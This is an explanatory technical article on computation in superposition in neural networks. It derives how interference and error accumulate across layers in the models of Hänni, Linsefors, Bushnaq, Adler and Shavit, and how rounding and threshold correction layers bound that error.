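# Error Accumulation and Correction in Multi-Layer Computation in Superposition

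## What does it mean to compute in superposition, and where does interference come from?

A neural network computes in superposition when it computes more quantities than it has neurons by having many quantities share the same neurons. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal numbers to find out what it computes. Because the quantities share neurons, each one slightly interferes with the reading of the others, and a layer that computes on the resulting inaccurate values can pass the error on or amplify it. A network with many layers therefore needs some way to limit the error.

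### Features, neurons and layers

The simplest kind of network, a multilayer perceptron, passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step is called ReLU, where ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Without it, each output of a stack of layers would be a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant, which a single layer could compute. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, D, and their outputs form the layer's activation vector, a point in D-dimensional space.

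A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the colour red and a left-facing curve as examples for an image classifier. They note that it would be convenient if each neuron represented one feature. There may be far too many features for that. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) cite earlier researchers who found about twelve million interpretable features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the true number might be orders of magnitude higher.

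Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are consistent with superposition but do not prove it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network with two features and two neurons can produce the same mixed responses if its two perpendicular feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

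### How large the interference is

Let fₖ be the value of feature k, 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and let φₖ be its direction, a vector of length 1. With m features the activation vector is

a = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + fₘφₘ.

To recover feature k, a later neuron can take a weighted sum of the activations. The result is the read-off of the feature. If the weights are the entries of φₖ itself, the read-off comes to

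φₖ·a = fₖ + (the sum of fⱼ φₖ·φⱼ over all other features j).

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. The interference would be zero if all the directions were at right angles to each other, but D dimensions allow only D such directions. Superposition uses m > D directions that are nearly at right angles.

Suppose the directions are random. The squares of the D coordinates of φₖ add up to 1, so each square averages 1/D. By symmetry, we can treat a second random direction as a coordinate axis, so its overlap with φₖ is typically about 1/√D in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. When s features are active, the read-off of an absent feature includes s of these overlaps. The mean squares of independent terms with random signs add, so the interference has a mean square of s/D and a typical size of √(s/D). For D = 10,000 and s = 4, this is √(4/10,000) = 0.02,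 which is a small error when the read-off only needs to distinguish 0 from 1.

The estimate does not depend on m, so adding features does not change the typical read-off error as long as no more of them are active at once. But with more features, a large error in at least one read-off becomes more likely. The largest of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations from the mean, a rule that *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) uses for its worst cases. With a million features, the worst read-off on a given input is therefore off by about 0.1, which is still tolerable.

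Increasing the number of active features does much more harm. With 2,500 features active at once, the same layer has a typical interference of 0.5, and about one in six absent features is wrongly read as present. This is why all the theory assumes sparsity, meaning that s is much smaller than m and D. Choosing the directions more carefully would not remove the need for sparsity. Shi and colleagues restate Welch's result that the average squared overlap of m unit vectors in D dimensions is at least (m − D)/(D(m − 1)). When m is much larger than D, this bound is close to 1/D, which random directions already achieve.

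A nonlinear reading can be more accurate than a linear one in favourable cases. For example, two features can share a single number, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value, and a ReLU for each sign recovers both exactly unless they occur together. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear reading of this code misses half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Whether a layer "contains" a feature therefore depends on what kind of reading is allowed.

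### What the next layer needs

The input weights of a neuron compute a weighted sum, so a linear read-off is the natural standard for values that a further layer will use. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, build their theory on it. A layer has an ε-linear representation of its features if each feature k has a read-off vector rₖ such that

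|rₖ·a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

for every input x. The vector rₖ may differ from the direction φₖ. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues use a ReLU to clean each read-off and count only the average error. Reading all m features that way takes a layer of m neurons, which a network in superposition does not have.

The more common definition of a linearly represented feature is weaker. It requires only linear separability, meaning that some weighted sum is higher on every input that has the feature than on every input that lacks it. The gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small, which is a problem when a layer has to compute something from the feature, such as its AND with another feature (1 if both are present, 0 otherwise).

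Hänni and colleagues use points (x₁, x₂) in a square running from −1 to 1 to illustrate the problem. The first feature is present when x₁ is positive and the second when x₂ is positive. Both are separable. But two points with the same x₂, one with x₁ = 0.001 and the other with x₁ = −0.001, differ in the first feature even though they are very close together. A ReLU layer with given weights can increase the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor, so points that start close enough together stay close. No read-off can then return nearly 1 for one and nearly 0 for the other, so the layer cannot compute the AND of the two features to any fixed accuracy.

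The paper makes the stronger claim that no ReLU layer can make the AND even separable in this example. This is wrong, since three ReLU neurons are enough to compute the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is positive exactly when both are. Still, there is no usable margin, because interference of 0.02 would swamp a value of 0.001.

Gates on ε-linear representations compose. If two read-offs are each within ε of the true values, their sum is above 2 − 2ε when both features are present and below 1 + 2ε otherwise, so a neuron can distinguish the two cases as long as ε is below 1/4. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which computes the AND of exact values, has an error of up to 2ε on these read-offs, so interference can compound with depth.

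### Storing features and computing with them

A layer needs a width of only order log m to keep m features readable at a fixed accuracy and a fixed s, so the number of features it can store grows exponentially with its width. Computing new features requires a much wider layer, as Adler and Shavit show with a counting argument. They consider an architecture that can compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, given suitable weights. Even a single set of m′ pairs has m′! orderings, and each ordering needs its own setting of the weights. Distinguishing these settings takes about m′ log m′ bits. A layer of width D has about D² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, D must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). D neurons can therefore compute at most about D²/log D features.

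This limit applies to an architecture that has to handle every list. Shi and colleagues stress that a particular function may need less, as the universal AND described below does.

Usage of the term "computation in superposition" varies somewhat. Linsefors and Bushnaq use it only when a network represents features in superposition and performs more computations on them than it has neurons, over several layers. They require several layers because a single layer can be given its inputs in whatever arrangement makes its computation easiest, whereas a later layer has to use what the earlier one produced. *Compressed Computation* (2025) uses its title phrase for a separate difficulty, the limited number of parameters and nonlinear units a network has to compute with.

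### The universal AND in one layer

The universal AND task is to compute the AND of every pair among m features, of which at most s are active. One neuron per pair does this exactly, but 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, including each feature with a small probability p and giving it weight 1. With a bias of −1, the neuron outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. To read off the AND of features k and l, they average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

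If both features are active, every neuron in this shared group outputs at least 1. If only one is active, a neuron in the group stays at zero unless its subset contains another active feature. If neither is active, the neuron activates only if its subset contains at least two other active features. Interference comes from these chance overlaps, which sparsity keeps rare. For D = 10,000, s = 4 and p = 0.05, a pair shares about p²D = 25 neurons, and the expected read-off is 1.1 if both features in the pair are active, 0.15 if one is, and about 0.015 if neither is. For a typical pair, a threshold of one half separates the first case from the other two by a wide margin, and 1,000 features then need 10,000 neurons instead of 499,500.

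A proof has to cover every pair of features, including those that happen to share few neurons. Hänni and colleagues set p = (log m)²/√D, which gives each pair about (log m)⁴ shared neurons, and they arrive at a width of order (log m)⁸/ε². As m grows, this width becomes far smaller than the m²/2 neurons of the plain design, but at realistic sizes it can be larger. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With ε = 0.1, and leaving out the unknown constant, the width is 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as one neuron per pair.

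So far, each feature has arrived on its own input line, without interference. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, each neuron sums the read-offs of all the features it reads, including the interference on each one. A neuron that reads pm features collects a typical noise of √(pms/D). In the numerical example, this reaches 1, the size of the signal, at m = 50,000. Reducing p lowers this noise, but below about 1/√D some pairs of features no longer share any neuron. For a fixed s, this wiring can therefore handle up to about D^1.5 input features, so it needs a width of about m^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues give that width in their abstract, though their theorem for superposed inputs states a smaller one, of order √m.

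The same paper proves that even a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias has an ε-linear representation of all the pairwise ANDs of clean inputs, once its width exceeds order 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors. The read-off for a pair of features adds the activations of the neurons to which both features contribute with the same sign and subtracts the rest. Because random weights suffice, it is more plausible that training could arrive at such computations. It also means that reading an AND from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it.

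### Two models and their notation

Theorists have mostly studied error over many layers in two settings. Hänni and colleagues study the first, which has many binary features. A network of width D imitates a logical circuit with m values in each layer. Each gate computes a value from at most two values in the previous layer, and at most s of the m values in any layer equal 1.

The second setting, from Linsefors and Bushnaq, embeds many small circuits in one large network. Each of the T circuits is a multilayer perceptron of width w, and only z of them are active on a given input. Neurons in an active circuit can take any value a ReLU can output, while those in an inactive circuit are all zero. The large network's width D is smaller than Tw, so the circuits have to share neurons. Each neuron of a small circuit is spread over S neurons of the large network, where S is called the redundancy,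 and its value is read off by averaging over those S neurons.

Interference between overlapping circuits follows the same law as before. Each of a circuit's w neuron positions has its own block of D/w network neurons. Two circuits that each occupy S neurons in a block collide with probability of about S²w/D. By construction they share at most one neuron, so a collision lets through 1/S of the other circuit's value. The mean square interference is therefore (S²w/D)(1/S²) = w/D per active circuit, and z active circuits produce a typical interference of √(zw/D), or about 0.06 for D = 10,000, w = 10 and z = 4. This typical error does not depend on the redundancy S, but S still limits the worst case, because no single active circuit can contribute more than 1/S of its value.

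The letter d means something different in almost every one of these works, and m changes its meaning too.

| Quantity | Symbol | Hänni and colleagues | Linsefors and Bushnaq | Adler and Shavit | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the network | D | d | D | n | m |
| Number of features | m | m | – | m (inputs), m′ (outputs) | d |
| Features active at once | s | s | – | v | k |
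| Number of small circuits | T | – | T | – | – |
| Width of each small circuit | w | – | d | – | – |
| Circuits active at once | z | – | z | – | – |

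## How fast does the error grow with depth if nothing removes it?

A small circuit embedded in a large network picks up a typical error of √(zw/D) in one layer, where z is the number of active circuits, w the width of each circuit and D the width of the network. If nothing removes this error, each further layer multiplies it by about √(Tw/D), where T is the total number of circuits, active or not. When the circuits have to share neurons, Tw is larger than D, so this factor is above 1 and the error grows exponentially with depth.

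### Why a second layer differs from a first

In Linsefors and Bushnaq's scheme, each layer's weight matrix in the large network is the sum of T pieces, one per circuit, and is the same for every input. Each piece reads its circuit's w values from the previous layer by averaging over the S neurons that hold each value. It then multiplies these values by the circuit's own small weight matrix and writes each result onto the S neurons that hold it in the next layer.

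The first layer can skip the reading, because each circuit's first multiplication can be done in advance, when the network's inputs are prepared. The only error after the first layer is therefore the overlap error of √(zw/D). Linsefors and Bushnaq point out that training can produce the same shortcut, but no later layer can use it.

An inactive circuit's true values are all zero, but it shares neurons with active circuits, so its read-off gives a small false value. This would do little harm if the network only stored values, but in a network that computes, the inactive circuit's weights multiply the false value and write the product onto the circuit's neurons in the next layer. Some of those neurons also belong to active circuits, so what leaked out of the active circuits in one layer returns to them as noise in the next. This noise depends on T as well as on z because a circuit's weights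 stay in the weight matrix even when the circuit is inactive.

A toy model with a single layer of computation has the leak but not the return, so it never produces the largest error and doesn't need a mechanism to limit it. If such a model doesn't learn one, that is weak evidence that deeper networks don't either. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest adding noise to the inputs of a one-layer model to imitate the conditions of a later layer.

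### Deriving the growth factor

Suppose that after some layer the read-off of every circuit has an error with mean square ε². Errors leak from one circuit to another at the same rate as signals, so on average one circuit adds wε²/D to the mean square error of another. If the contributions from the T circuits have independent random signs, their mean squares add, and the new mean square error is about (Tw/D)ε². Each layer therefore multiplies the root mean square error by about √(Tw/D).

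Starting from √(zw/D) at layer 1, the typical error at layer l is then about

√(zw/D) × (Tw/D)^((l − 1)/2).

An active circuit has two further errors at layer 2, one from new overlap with the other active circuits and one from its own error at layer 1. Each is about √((z − 1)w/D), which is smaller than the returning noise. Linsefors and Bushnaq also consider ReLUs that interference wrongly switches on or off, and find that the other terms already cover the resulting error.

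The derivation assumes that the ReLUs let the error through, that a circuit's own weights leave the size of an error roughly unchanged, and that the weights of different circuits are unrelated, so their errors partly cancel.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers, not ones from Linsefors and Bushnaq, and sets every constant in the formula to 1. A network of width D = 10,000 contains T = 25,000 circuits of width w = 4, with z = 5 of them active. The circuits have 100,000 neurons in total, ten times as many as the network, so the error grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, per layer. It is √(20/10,000), or about 0.045, at layer 1 and rises to 0.14 at layer 2, 0.45 at layer 3 and 1.4 at layer 4. The signal has a size of about 1, so it is lost by layer 4.

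Suppose the redundancy is S = 10. Any two circuits then share a neuron with probability S²w/D, or 4%, so each circuit overlaps with about 1,000 others. Together, the five active circuits overlap with about 4,600 inactive ones, and after layer 1, most of these have a false value of about a tenth of the signal. At layer 2, an active circuit overlaps with about 185 of these inactive circuits, and each passes on a tenth of its false value, or 0.01. With random signs, the 185 contributions add up to about √185 × 0.01, or 0.14, which matches the formula.

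If all 185 contributions had the same sign instead of random signs, they would add up to almost 2 and the signal would be lost at layer 2. Linsefors and Bushnaq warn that errors can add up systematically in this way when many circuits do similar things.

The count also assumes that a circuit has different neighbours in each layer. If the neighbours stayed the same, all 1,000 would hold a leak from the active circuit, and the noise returning to that circuit would be about √1,000 × 0.01, or 0.32. Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed this only when they implemented their construction, which now reshuffles the neighbours at every layer.

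A plain ReLU does not stop the growth either. It sets negative disturbances to zero, so they no longer cancel the positive ones when the read-off averages over the S neurons. If the disturbances at layer 2 follow a normal distribution around zero, an inactive circuit has a read-off error of about 0.2 with the ReLU, compared with 0.14 without it. To block the error, a neuron needs a threshold that keeps its output at zero until the disturbance reaches a certain size.

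Changing the size of the network gives a feel for the formula. The first row below is the example itself.

| Width D | Circuits T | Tw/D | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Error exceeds 1 at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 1.4 | – | 4 |
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 25,000 | 5 | 0.032 | 0.071 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 6 |
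| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 10 |

Making both the network and the number of circuits ten times larger allows only one more layer, because the starting error shrinks while the growth factor stays the same. Fitting fewer circuits into the network helps much more. The growth stops when Tw equals D, but at that point each circuit neuron could have its own network neuron, so there would be no reason to use superposition.

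### Circuits and gates that amplify their own errors

An error can also grow inside a single circuit. *Rotations in Superposition*, a later test of the construction with hand-coded weights, gives a simple example. Each circuit carries a value that is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is not, and every layer has to copy it. A single neuron computing ReLU(2x − 1) copies both exact values correctly. But if the value in an active circuit falls to 1 − ε, the next copy is 1 − 2ε. The error doubles with each layer, so an initial error of 0.04 becomes 0.64 after four layers.

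A wider network would make the initial error smaller, but the error would still double because the doubling comes from the circuit's own weights. The test therefore uses two neurons to make the copy, and it now also assumes that active circuits do not amplify noise. According to *rotations in superposition*, this assumption was "necessary all along", and without it even a tiny error can overwhelm the signal in a deep enough circuit.

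Logic gates have the same problem, since an AND neuron can double the error of its inputs, and a chain of gates can double it at every step. Hänni and colleagues note that the error may grow exponentially when a network emulates a deep logical circuit with one AND layer after another. They put a correction layer after each AND layer to prevent this.

One of their theorems shows how the amplification arises in a layer with random weights. It bounds the output error by the largest of three terms, one of which is √s times the incoming error, up to logarithmic factors. To compute the AND of two features, the layer relies on neurons close to the point where their ReLU switches on, because a ReLU is linear away from that point and a linear neuron cannot compute an AND. When many other features are active, they push most neurons far from that point, and only about one in √s stays close enough to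 be useful. The read-off has to scale up this weak signal by a factor of about √s, which scales up the error too.

With D = 10,000 and s = 16, an initial error of 0.04 could become 0.16 after one such layer and 0.64 after two, again with all constants set to 1. This growth is an upper bound, so the error in some networks may grow more slowly, but the theorem for one layer gives no useful guarantee for a long chain of layers.

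### More active features mean more interference

So far, the number of active circuits or features has stayed the same from layer to layer, but computation can increase it. If s input features are active, the universal AND has s(s − 1)/2 active outputs, one for each active pair. Even if a layer computes all of them perfectly, the next layer has to read from a vector that holds that many features in superposition. Hänni and colleagues note that the interference is therefore of order √(s²/D) on the outputs, compared with √(s/D) on the inputs.

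For a single layer with few active features, this makes little difference. With D = 10,000 and s = 4, there are 6 active pairs, and the interference only rises from 0.02 to 0.024. But if each later layer computes every pair of the previous layer's outputs, the number of active features grows from 6 to 15, 105 and then 5,460, and the interference rises to 0.039, 0.10 and 0.74 respectively. Once the number of active features is large, each layer roughly squares it and halves the result, so it grows faster than exponentially.

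This is an extreme case, because most of those outputs are duplicates. Four features can form only 11 different ANDs of two or more features, so a network that merged the duplicates would never have more than 11 active outputs. The other theoretical models rule out this kind of growth by assumption. Hänni and colleagues cap the number of active values at s in every layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that the circuits active at the start are the ones active throughout. In the comments on *rotations in superposition*, one author calls this assumption a convenience and expects that in a real network the earlier layers determine which circuits the later ones use.

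### The mistake in the 2024 calculation

The difference between one layer and several is easy to miss. Bushnaq and Jake Mendel missed it in the first version of the small-circuits framework, published in October 2024. In their large network, each layer added its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Each small circuit had its own random subspace of this stream, and the subspaces of different circuits overlapped slightly.

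Bushnaq and Mendel tried to show by induction that if the vector entering a layer is correct up to a small error, so is the vector leaving it. Their formula for the interference includes the weights of all T circuits but applies them only to the exact activations of the active circuits. It omits the error inherited from the previous layer, which the same weights also multiply. The result therefore holds for one layer but not for several. A commenter who redid the calculation found the same noise in a single layer but far too much growth from one layer to the next.

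Linsefors and Bushnaq's June 2025 correction changed the construction as well as the calculation. It replaced the residual network with a plain multilayer perceptron and the random subspaces with small sets of neurons. It also requires the neurons of inactive circuits to stay at zero when a disturbance is small enough. Inactive circuits then mostly stop passing on the error they have picked up, and the error on active circuits grows only with the square root of the depth.

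The main conclusion of the 2024 work still stands. The number of circuits a network can hold scales with its number of weights, not its number of neurons. A note added to the top of the original post in August 2025 acknowledges the error and says it does not change the broader conclusions very much.

The slower growth lasts only while the errors stay below the threshold. In the tests of *rotations in superposition*, the predictions were mostly good for small errors but increasingly too low for larger ones. *Rotations in superposition* attributes this to large errors switching on neurons that no active circuit is using. Each of these neurons lets more noise through, which switches on more neurons, and the error returns to the rapid growth that the threshold should have prevented.

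### What a residual stream changes

In a plain multilayer perceptron, each layer replaces the previous layer's activations, so an error survives only if the next layer passes it on. A neuron that stays at zero passes on none of the error in its input. In a residual stream, each layer adds to the existing vector, so an error stays there until a later layer computes it and adds its negative. Neurons that stay at zero can keep a layer from adding new error, but they cannot remove error that earlier layers wrote.

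Suppose a layer reads an error of size ε and produces a new, unrelated error of size gε. A plain network keeps only the new error, while a residual stream keeps both, with a combined size of √(1 + g²) × ε. In the example, where g = 3.2, the residual stream raises the growth factor only to 3.3, because the new error is much larger than the old one.

The difference is much greater when the layers suppress noise well. If g is 0.5, the error in a plain network halves each layer, while in a residual stream it grows by 12% per layer, or about threefold over ten layers. Even if g is zero, the original error in a residual stream never shrinks. A method that limits error in a plain network may therefore fail in a residual one. Linsefors and Bushnaq say their results can be extended to residual streams only if the circuits are embedded differently from the 2024 version, because otherwise the error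 would not be contained.

The stream also keeps the correct values that earlier layers wrote, and these cause interference too. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate a sufficient width for a stream with random feature directions, to which the network writes each active output once. They use threshold units, which output exactly 0 or 1. This width is proportional to K log Q, where K is the largest number of features active in the stream before any read and Q is the total number of reads. For pairwise ANDs with the threshold halfway between the two cases it has to separate, it is roughly 16 K log Q. For a million reads, that is about 2,200 if K is 10 and about 22,000 if K is 100.

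The outputs are exact, so no error passes between layers as long as every unit gives the right answer. The proof by Li and colleagues considers an ideal run of the network in which every unit does so, and bounds the probability that any read goes wrong. The network must therefore be wide enough to handle all the features accumulated in the stream, even when every earlier step was correct.

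## How can a layer restore clean binary values?

A layer can restore binary values by rounding, which returns a slightly noisy 0 or 1 to its exact value. In superposition, the layer has fewer neurons than features, so it has to round neurons that each mix many features, rather than round each feature separately. This still works if the layer spreads the features thinly enough that every neuron would hold a small whole number without noise, and the noise on each neuron stays below a fixed tolerance.

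Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that restores clean binary values to stop error from growing in deep logical circuits. Adler and Shavit use a threshold for the same purpose. Both methods erase earlier error completely when they succeed, but the number of features they can handle depends on how much noise each neuron collects.

### Reading, writing and rounding

The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues takes an activation vector from which each of the m binary features can be read with an error of at most ε, and returns a vector that represents the same features differently.

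The layer first reads an estimate of every feature. It then writes each estimate onto a random set of neurons, adding or subtracting it at random on each one. Each feature reaches any given neuron with probability p = 1/√(sD), so it reaches about pD = √(D/s) neurons. Reading and writing are both weighted sums, so a single D × D weight matrix can do both, and the network never has to hold the m estimates separately.

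With D = 10,000 and s = 4, p is 1/200 and each feature reaches about 50 neurons, so four active features occupy about 200. If all the estimates were exact, these neurons would hold 1 or −1, except for one or two that belong to two active features and hold 2, 0 or −2. The other neurons would hold 0.

Because the estimates are inexact, the neurons are slightly off these whole numbers, and the layer rounds them. The building block is a single step:

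step(x) = 3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)).

The step is 0 for x up to 1/3, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from 2/3 onwards. Four of these steps make a staircase:

round(x) = step(x) + step(x − 1) − step(−x) − step(−x − 1).

If x is within 1/3 of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, the staircase returns exactly that integer. For example, 0.9 becomes 1 and −0.2 becomes 0. Between the flat parts, the staircase has a slope of 3, so 0.4 becomes 0.2 and 0.6 becomes 0.8. Each staircase uses eight ReLUs, so rounding D values uses 8D ReLUs, a constant factor that the Õ notation leaves out.

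To read a feature from the rounded vector, the next layer averages the feature's neurons after undoing their signs.

### What remains after rounding

If every neuron is within 1/3 of its intended value, rounding corrects the errors completely. The rounded vector then depends only on which features are active, so two inputs with the same active features give exactly the same vector.

The read-offs are still inexact, because the features overlap in their new arrangement too. In the example, an absent feature has 50 neurons, and each of the four active features reaches any given one of them with probability 1/200. On average, one of the 50 neurons carries a value of 1 or −1 from an active feature, which changes the read-off by 1/50, or 0.02. In general, this new interference is typically of size √(s/D), the same as for random directions. The paper's theorem for this layer (Theorem 21) bounds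 the output error by this amount times a factor of order log D.

This bound does not depend on the incoming error, so a second correction layer right after the first would not help. In the main text of their paper, Hänni and colleagues instead say that the layer divides the incoming error by a large factor, which can only be true while the incoming error is well above √(s/D).

Spreading each feature over many neurons also protects it if a few neurons round to the wrong number. With 50 neurons per feature, one neuron that is off by 1 changes the read-off by only 0.02. The next correction layer can repair this because it writes the estimate onto new neurons and rounds again. Even 16 such errors in the same direction would leave the read-off within 1/3 of its true value, though with almost no room for other noise. If more neurons fail, rounding can turn a disturbed value into a clean but wrong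 one, which later layers cannot distinguish from a correct value.

### Collision and interference

The layer can fail in two ways. One is a collision, where several active features reach the same neuron. Two active features cause no extra error, because the staircase can return their sum and the √(s/D) term already includes their overlap. Three features with the same sign add up to 3, which the staircase cuts to 2. In the example, only about one input in 200 has any neuron with three active features. The proof assumes that s is below D^(1/3), about 21 for D = 10,000, which keeps the error from collisions within the stated output error.

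Interference is the more serious limit. Each neuron adds up the estimates of all the features that reach it, and nearly all of these features are absent. Their estimates should be zero but can be off by up to ε. A neuron receives pm = m/√(sD) estimates, and because the signs are random, their errors add up to a typical noise of

ε × √(m/√(sD)).

The noise has to stay below 1/3, which gives the condition

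ε < (1/3) × (sD)^(1/4) / m^(1/2).

The theorem uses a slightly different condition, ε < K × D^(1/4) / (m^(1/2) s^(1/4)), where K is a product of powers of log D. Here s^(1/4) is in the denominator, whereas in the noise calculation it is in the numerator. This makes the theorem's condition stricter by a factor of √s, so it is safe to rely on.

### Why the number of features stops at D^1.5

The incoming error has to be small enough for the rounding to work, but a vector in superposition always has a typical interference of about √(s/D). The layer is only useful if this unavoidable error is below the largest error it can tolerate. For a fixed s, and without constants and logarithms, this means

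1/√D < D^(1/4) / m^(1/2),

which gives m^(1/2) < D^(3/4), or m < D^1.5. As m approaches D^1.5, the range of errors that the layer can both receive and reduce shrinks to nothing.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) derives the limit in the same way, by matching the correction layer's tolerance to the unavoidable interference. It describes D^1.5 as the range in which the published construction is certain to work. The calculation does not show that every network must fail beyond that range.

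The limit depends on how many neurons each feature reaches. If each feature reached fewer, each neuron would add up fewer estimates and collect less noise. The typical read-off error would stay at √(s/D), because the read-off would average over fewer neurons but also meet fewer overlaps. But the worst-case error would be larger, because one overlap changes a read-off by 1/(pD). With p = 1/√(sD), this change equals √(s/D), so the worst error is not much larger than the typical one. Hänni and colleagues need this because their guarantee has to cover every feature.

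### What the Õ notation hides

The D^1.5 limit leaves out constants and logarithms, which matter a lot at realistic sizes. The following example is not from Hänni and colleagues. It uses D = 10,000 and s = 4, sets the hidden constants to 1, and assumes an incoming error of √(s/D) = 0.02, the lowest a correction layer can produce. The noise on each neuron is then 0.02 × √(m/200).

| Features m | Estimates added up in each neuron | Typical noise on a neuron | Neurons with noise above 1/3 |
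|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 15 | 0.08 | about 1 in 60,000 |
| 50,000 | 250 | 0.32 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 81% |

The last row has D^1.5 = 1,000,000 features, the number that the formula seems to allow. The typical noise there is more than four times the tolerance, and the rounding returns mostly wrong numbers.

With 50,000 features, the typical noise is just below the tolerance, but the noise in almost a third of the neurons exceeds it. Because each read-off averages 50 neurons, the features do not disappear. But if the noise is normally distributed, the layer increases the read-off error from about 0.02 to about 0.05.

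Only the first row is safe, and 3,000 features do not need superposition, because each could have a neuron to itself.

The incoming error is often larger than 0.02. After a layer that computes ANDs, it is of order s/√D, or 0.04 in the example, which doubles the noise. About 24% of the neurons then exceed the tolerance, even with only as many features as neurons (10,000).

These problems shrink as the network grows. Suppose that the incoming error is again √(s/D) and that even the noisiest neuron has to stay within the tolerance. The largest of D normally distributed noises is about √(2 log D) times the typical one, so the limit becomes

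m ≈ D^1.5 / (18 √s log D),

with the natural logarithm. For s = 4, this is larger than D only when D is above about 200,000. A million neurons could handle about two million features. The exponent of 1.5 is therefore correct for very large networks, but at a width of 10,000 this layer does not correct errors in superposition.

### Alternating computation and correction

A correction layer computes nothing new, so a deep network has to alternate correction layers with layers that compute new values. Hänni and colleagues use 2L layers to imitate a logical circuit with L layers of gates, with one AND layer and one correction layer for each layer of gates.

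The AND layer in this network computes the AND of only the roughly m pairs that the circuit needs, out of all m²/2 pairs. This is enough for other gates too, because the output of any two-input gate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs and their AND. For example, a OR b equals a + b − (a AND b), so the next layer can read the output of an OR gate as a weighted sum, though the errors from reading the three terms add up.

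Each cycle starts with read-off errors of about √(s/D). The AND layer raises them to order s/√D, because it can have more active outputs than active inputs. The correction layer then reads the gate outputs, writes them onto new neurons and rounds them, which brings the errors back to about √(s/D). Each cycle therefore starts at the same error level, so the error bound doesn't grow with the number of cycles.

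For this to work, the error of s/√D after the AND layer must meet the correction layer's input condition. Substituting this error into the condition stated in the theorem gives m < D^1.5/s^2.5, so the width D must be at least of order m^(2/3) s^(5/3). The theorem for deep circuits (Theorem 8) requires a slightly larger width of Õ(m^(2/3) s²). It covers circuits whose depth L is at most a power of m and which have at most s active values in any layer.

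The probability of failure still adds up across layers, which limits the depth. If each layer failed on one input in a billion, a network of 1,000 layers would fail on at most one in a million. Hänni and colleagues prove that the probability of failure at each step is "negligible", meaning that as m grows, it eventually falls below 1/m^c for every fixed power c. The total probability of failure therefore remains negligible if the number of steps is a fixed power of m.

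The AND layer with random Gaussian weights would need an additional step in such a chain, because its proof assumes that all activation vectors have about the same length, but the length varies with the number of active features. Hänni and colleagues therefore add a two-layer network that measures the vector's length and adds a random direction to bring the length to a fixed value. This raises the depth of the AND computation from one layer to three.

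### A threshold on each neuron

Adler and Shavit also clean the neurons instead of the features, but they represent the features differently. Their simplest task only moves m features to new places, which is close to what the correction layer does. Each feature is present on a random set of order log m neurons, always with a weight of +1. The network reads a feature by averaging its neurons, then writes the estimate onto a new random set.

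Each neuron should now hold 0 or 1, and a threshold restores these values in two steps:

y = ReLU(x − 1/4), followed by 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

The result is exactly 0 if x is at most 1/4 and exactly 1 if x is at least 3/4. For example, 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 1. As long as all the intended zeros and ones stay within these limits, no error passes to the next layer, and the network can have any number of layers. Between 1/4 and 3/4, the formula rises in a straight line and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so Adler and Shavit are not quite right when they also describe the threshold as sending everything below 1/2 to 0 and everything else to 1.

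The noise calculation is similar to the earlier one, except that the errors now all have the same sign and cannot cancel. Let p be the probability that a feature occupies a given neuron. Each neuron adds up about pm estimates, and the estimate of an absent feature averages about sp, because that is the share of its neurons that active features also occupy. The average noise on a neuron is therefore

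s × m × p².

If each feature occupies log m neurons, p is (log m)/D and the noise is s × m × (log m)²/D². The noise stays constant if m grows like D²/(log m)², so this representation can handle far more than D^1.5 features when D is large.

The constant factor in the width also matters. Adler and Shavit give the width as of order √m log m. If D is exactly √m log m, the formula gives an average noise of s. With two active features that is 2, eight times the tolerance of 1/4. Tripling the width reduces the average to 2/9, or about 0.22. A million features would then need about 41,000 neurons, and somewhat more in practice because some neurons receive more noise than the average. These numbers are again only an illustration, but Adler and Shavit's proof takes the same approach in general, increasing the width by a constant factor until the noise is small enough.

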